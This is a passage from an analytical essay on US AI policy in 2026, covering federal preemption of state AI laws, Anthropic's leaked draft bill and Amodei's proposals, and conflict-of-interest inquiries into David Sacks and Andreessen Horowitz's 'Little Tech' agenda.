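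Many critics of these proposals would accept preemption on better terms, though they often sound opposed to it altogether. Carson said in 2025 that there was "room for a debate" about overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, says a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it sets robust federal rules on the same subjects. He thinks most of the safety community would support that or stay neutral.

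The whistleblowers come closer to opposing preemption itself, since they would not accept even better federal protections in exchange for it. Some state legislators also object on principle, because they think states should be free to experiment when Congress is slow. Even the strictest federal standard would not fully satisfy them. A strict standard could satisfy Bullock, who wants federal regulators involved because Illinois cannot match their expertise or authority.

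### The case for overriding the states

The fullest argument on the other side is the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which a coalition of organisations sent to Congress on 28 January 2026. Like a16z, the signatories object to a patchwork of state laws, citing hundreds of state AI bills, and they add that customers end up paying for it. They also object on democratic grounds that a few large states can set the rules for the whole country, because a company will seldom build a separate model for each state, and a voter in Ohio has no say over a law passed in Sacramento. They want a temporary override, during which existing laws would still apply, to give Congress time to write a national framework.

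The point about Ohio is good, but an override would give that voter a say only if Congress then acted. Existing laws would help less than the letter implies, because laws against fraud or negligence mostly apply after someone is harmed and do not require a developer to publish a safety plan beforehand.

State laws on advanced models also conflict less than one might expect from the number of bills. Many bills never pass, and Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. The rules do differ in some ways. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But a company can comply with all three by meeting the shorter deadline.

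The coalition also has little historical support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not usually override state laws without a federal replacement, and that differences between those laws are not usually enough to justify doing so. It also found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single national one. That suggests a temporary override could make federal regulation less likely, because companies freed from state rules would have less reason to accept federal ones.

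### Sacks on panic and regulatory capture

Sacks's more basic objection is that safety researchers are wrong about the danger, hence his comparison with a moral panic. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer" story, in which one model rapidly improves itself and leaves its rivals far behind, had failed. The leading models, he said, had stayed close together.

His observation was a fair reply to people who feared a single runaway system. It is much less reassuring about hacking, because several companies with similar models can each release something dangerous, and a close race gives each of them a reason to cut corners. Sacks himself puts Mythos on the level of a cyber weapon, so he and the researchers now differ mainly about what comes next, which nobody can settle by pointing to past models. But the government's alarm over Mythos and Fable is unlikely to be a panic spread by safety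 campaigners, since this administration had ignored them for months.

In October 2025 Sacks also accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation is worth taking seriously because Anthropic funds groups that campaign for regulation and would compete with any startup the rules kept out. But the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. NetChoice, which represents several technology giants, complained about the draft's audits, which would be surprising if such rules helped big companies. The best evidence for Sacks's suspicion appeared a year later, and safety advocates attacked it most fiercely.

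### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for advanced models, but not state child-safety and civil-rights laws. One of the laws it would override is the California law that Anthropic (2025) had endorsed a year earlier, arguing that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic had said even then that it would prefer federal rules, so overriding the law was not in itself a reversal, and the dispute was over what would replace it.

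Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. No other agency or official could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

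The draft also required outside evaluators but set no standards for them. They could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, the same flaw he had found in Illinois. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he preferred its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. He also objected that Commerce could not raise the standards, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

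Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, because in June the government had forced it to withdraw a product without a hearing. But requiring one would also protect reckless companies from careful officials. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's newest ideas were not ready for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded. He argued that a draft bill is a starting point for negotiations with lawmakers, and that Anthropic had started too low.

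On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He would let the government block risky training, whereas the leaked bill dealt only with a model's release or use. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. The October draft will look like a poor first attempt if Anthropic lobbies for a bill with these powers, but its critics will have good reason to discount the essay if the company keeps promoting something close to that draft.

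Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei has more support outside Anthropic than Terry (2026) suggests in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, which describes a chilly reception. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him when he called for a slowdown in September. Democratic leaders also want a bill, and from January they will control which bills reach a vote. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and Stanton reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

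## Does the tech right serve its own financial interests? The Sacks inquiries and the Little Tech argument

Sacks says Anthropic wants rules that would enrich it. Democrats make much the same accusation against Sacks, who helped to set AI and cryptocurrency policy for 14 months while his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, held stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Critics also doubt Andreessen and Horowitz's claim that they oppose regulation on behalf of startups. Silverman's theory that the industry backed Trump in return for favours is hard to test for the industry as a whole, but it is easier to test in these two cases because the investors and the White House put a good deal in writing.

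### What the law forbids

An official has a conflict of interest when a decision he helps make could affect his own finances. Self-dealing means he uses his office to enrich himself. Anyone who can see an official's duties and investments can spot a conflict, but proving self-dealing takes evidence of what he did and why. An official with a serious conflict may still give honest advice.

Federal law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests, whether or not they make money. An official can avoid the conflict by selling the investment, staying out of the matter, or getting an ethics waiver, which is written permission to take part. The official's own agency grants the waiver if it finds the interest "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the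 official's work.

Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary official who may serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Such employees may keep outside jobs, and Sacks remained a partner at Craft. Special government employees can also keep their financial disclosures confidential, as Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures* explains.

### Warren's first two letters

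On 2 March 2025 Trump named five cryptocurrencies he wanted in a national reserve, and the global crypto market jumped by about $300 billion in value. Four days later Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks to ask who had helped choose the five and whether anyone working on the policy had traded beforehand. She pointed out that Craft had backed Bitwise, whose main index had the same five as its largest holdings. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because the five were also the largest cryptocurrencies of their kind and almost any broad index would have held them. Sacks said he had sold all his cryptocurrency before Trump took office, and Craft said it had sold its stake in Bitwise.

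The White House had given Sacks a waiver the day before Warren wrote. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, it covered matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", which means rules for the whole industry rather than, for example, a contract with one company. Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. The White House accepted that he could still affect the value of the remaining assets, but reasoned that they made up less than 3.8% of his investments.

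A percentage is a sensible way to judge temptation, since a very rich man may not bend policy for a sum that would tempt most people. But 3.8% of $1 billion, for example, is $38 million, and the public could not work out the actual amount because Sacks's disclosure was confidential.

Sacks did not reply, so on 5 May Warren wrote to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked what his investments were worth in total, and whether the office had been consulted about the waiver and had supported it. She had reason to ask about the office's role, because Trump had fired its director a month before the waiver, and the White House had written in the waiver that the decision was ultimately its own.

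### Did Sacks exceed 130 days?

On 17 September Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other lawmakers asked Sacks for a list of every day he had worked for the government. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), they count from the inauguration on 20 January. Sacks would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day, or on 25 July if he had worked only weekdays and taken the five federal holidays off.

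Both dates are based on him working full time, which he denied doing. In December 2024 he had said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. A year has about 250 working days, so half would be 125, just inside the limit. But any day with more than trivial government work counts, wherever the official spends it. Six more days of phone calls and emails from California would have put him over the limit. The lawmakers therefore asked whether he had taken meetings or answered official emails while in California.

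Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026. *David Sacks says he's no longer White House AI, crypto czar* quotes him saying of the 130 days that "we've now used up that time", and Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, adds that he had not served them consecutively. That is arithmetically possible. He would have averaged just over two days a week if he meant 130 days since the inauguration, or two and a half if he meant 130 days in the previous year, in which case he could lawfully have worked other days before that.

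Either figure seems low, but possible, for someone who drafted policy, promoted a bill in Congress and negotiated a chip deal in the Middle East. Even a count above 130 days might not prove a violation, because a special government employee's status depends on how long the government expects him to serve, and officials could have underestimated in good faith. The lawmakers showed only that he might have broken the limit. A log of his working days would do much to settle whether he did.

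Warren and Stansbury also want to change the rules through their bill, the SEER Act, described in *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Under the bill, the White House would have needed the ethics office's agreement to issue Sacks's waivers. Sacks would also have had to publish his disclosure and stay out of more decisions that affected his investments.

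### The New York Times investigation

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (30 November 2025) gives the fullest account of Sacks's finances. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through Craft, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A second waiver, for AI, classed only 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names.

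The total of 449 probably exaggerates the problem, since by 2025 almost every software company advertised some use of AI. It also counts a tiny stake the same as a large one. Sacks's filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates he sold others, so the reporters could not tell whether he had profited.

Their best example is BitGo, which provides services to companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady price of $1. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, and Craft owned 7.8% of BitGo, a stake worth more than $130 million at the company's 2023 valuation. After the law passed, BitGo advertised that its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo, but a law that expands the stablecoin business can help BitGo without naming it. The stake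 was a conflict of interest, though the White House had waived it. It is much weaker evidence of self-dealing, because members of both parties voted for the law and Sacks might well have supported it without the stake.

The Times also examined his podcast, *All-In*, which was originally going to be the only host of a White House AI summit in July 2025. It offered sponsors a private reception and other events for $1 million each. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, insisted on a second host. Hoffman said the reception never took place and *All-In* lost money on the summit.

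Sacks called the article a "bogus narrative" and hired a defamation firm to write to the newspaper, which stood by its reporting. His main defence, given on *All-In*, is that he sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments to take the job, "at a substantial cost to my net worth". A large loss is plausible, since he gave up shares in Musk's xAI and other AI companies during a boom. But his policies could still have raised the value of the shares he kept.

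He also says the ethics office approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. The law required the White House only to consult the office, so the office's approval would be stronger evidence in his favour than the waivers alone. Warren's unanswered questions about the office's advice therefore still matter. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, calls the waivers a "sham" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) and likens them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

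### What a Democratic Congress could find out

Sacks still has a potential conflict of interest after leaving the czar post. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group hostile to Sacks, 12 of the 13 members of the science council he now co-chairs are executives or investors with significant interests in AI. The council only makes recommendations, but Sacks can also talk to Trump directly. Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, relays the Journal's report that White House officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit by blocking regulation. Some of his colleagues seem to have been suspicious, but the report doesn't show that they found anything.

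In November the newsletter Transformer published *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026), which reported that a Utah filing named three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Two were Craft's president, Mark Woolway, and its chief operating officer, Brian Murray. The third appears to be a fundraiser close to Vance. Craft replied that it does not fund or take part in the group, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

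Sacks endorsed the group when it launched in March, and the group posts videos of him and repeats his warnings about regulatory capture. But the filing does not show that he directs it. The group pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms, but its campaign committee closed without raising or spending anything. The group has since registered a lobbyist.

Until now Sacks could ignore Warren's letters. From 3 January Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony from officials, companies and private individuals. They could demand records of the days he worked, the dates of his sales, the size of his remaining stakes and the ethics office's advice, though the White House might fight some of these demands in court.

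House Democrats may not investigate Sacks first. *‘Lawyer up’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, plans to start with the Trump family's businesses. World Liberty Financial, the family's crypto company, is likely to be first. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

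Both inquiries could still lead to Sacks. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. The Revolving Door Project notes that this came weeks after the head of an Emirati sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into World Liberty. The timing justifies questions, but it does not show that the investment secured the chips. Sacks's spokeswoman says none of his holdings benefited from the deal.

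### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz have never hidden their financial interest in policy, but they say it coincides with the public's. In Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, they argue that large companies use regulation to shut out startups, and that America's economic and military strength depends on startups. Their argument has two premises:

1. Regulation burdens startups more than large companies.
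2. Andreessen Horowitz speaks for startups.

### Do AI laws burden startups most?

The first premise is often true, as a16z's example of the startup with no full-time lawyer suggests. McCune (2025), who runs government affairs at a16z, makes the firm's case in *The Precautionary Empire*. He says a five-person business should not have to meet standards designed for trillion-dollar companies, and compares AI bills to Dodd-Frank, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. More than a thousand community banks have closed since Congress passed it, while the largest banks have grown. But small American banks had been disappearing for decades before Dodd-Frank, so the law can't account for all of those closures.

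The premise fits poorly with California's law on advanced AI models, because the law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so crossing the threshold would take about 70 million hours of chip time, or around $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the price, but a startup that builds an app on another company's model is far below the threshold.

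Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety plan. A startup with less revenue could still cross the computing threshold if it raised enough money from investors. It would then have to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but a company that can spend $100 million on training can afford the legal help to do this.

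McCune replies that lawmakers do not always draw the line so carefully. He says some versions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have affected hobbyists and research labs. His objection to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, is stronger, because a small company can easily sell software that screens job applicants. But a16z wants governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how developers build it, and rules on use may well affect more startups than California's rules on the largest models do.

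Startups have a better complaint about federal testing. When officials test unreleased models behind closed doors, a large developer can assign security staff to work with them and learn what they look for, but a small company may have nobody to send and no published standard to follow. If the government is going to block models anyway, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, a published standard would help small companies more than having no rules.

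### Does Andreessen Horowitz speak for startups?

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, objects that the firm speaks for its portfolio, not for startups in general. Their interests overlap a good deal, since a venture capital firm makes money when small companies become large ones. But some of the agenda's demands suit investors better than startups as a whole. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. A sale to Google can make a startup's investors rich, but it also strengthens one of the incumbents that Andreessen and Horowitz blame for crushing competition. They also oppose a tax on unrealised capital gains, partly because they say it would "absolutely kill" venture capital.

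The firm also has ties to big technology companies. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, points out that Andreessen sits on Meta's board. In November 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement with Microsoft's leaders calling for AI regulation only where its benefits outweigh its costs. The firm has also invested in xAI and OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, so the company does not fit the Little Tech label. If Congress overrode California's law, OpenAI would be freed from requirements that never applied to most of a16z's smaller companies.

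Masnick also criticises the firm for staying silent when Trump's government imposed its own controls on AI. That silence, like the investors' continued loyalty to Trump, is only modest evidence about motive. The firm might have preferred to lobby in private, or might not have minded seeing a rival of OpenAI suffer.

### Election money and motive

The firm's election spending fits its founders' promise to support any candidate who backed their agenda. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a network funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, launched in August 2025 with $100 million. It works through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns.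 One praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Funding both messages suggests that the donors cared more about AI policy than about Trump's movement.

Anthropic has also given money to the nonprofit Public First Action, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the associated super PAC network. The company bars the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections. This restriction is meaningful, though the donations may still free other donors' money for campaigns. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on advanced models. But only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, which Sledge attributes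 to the networks noticing how unpopular AI had become.

Two Biden officials also joined Anthropic after leaving office. Tarun Chhabra had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute. Their cases differ from that of Sacks, who held his investments while making policy, but they still raise a fair concern, since officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it.

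An argument can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A startup's compliance costs don't depend on who calculates them, and a model that can attack banks is no safer because Anthropic profits from saying so. A financial motive is still a reason to check a claim against evidence from people with less at stake, especially when the claim relies on private information. California's thresholds are public, so anyone can check what a16z says about them without trusting the firm. Sacks's defence depends partly on records that he and the White House have not released, so his finances matter more to the case against him than a16z's do to the argument about startups.
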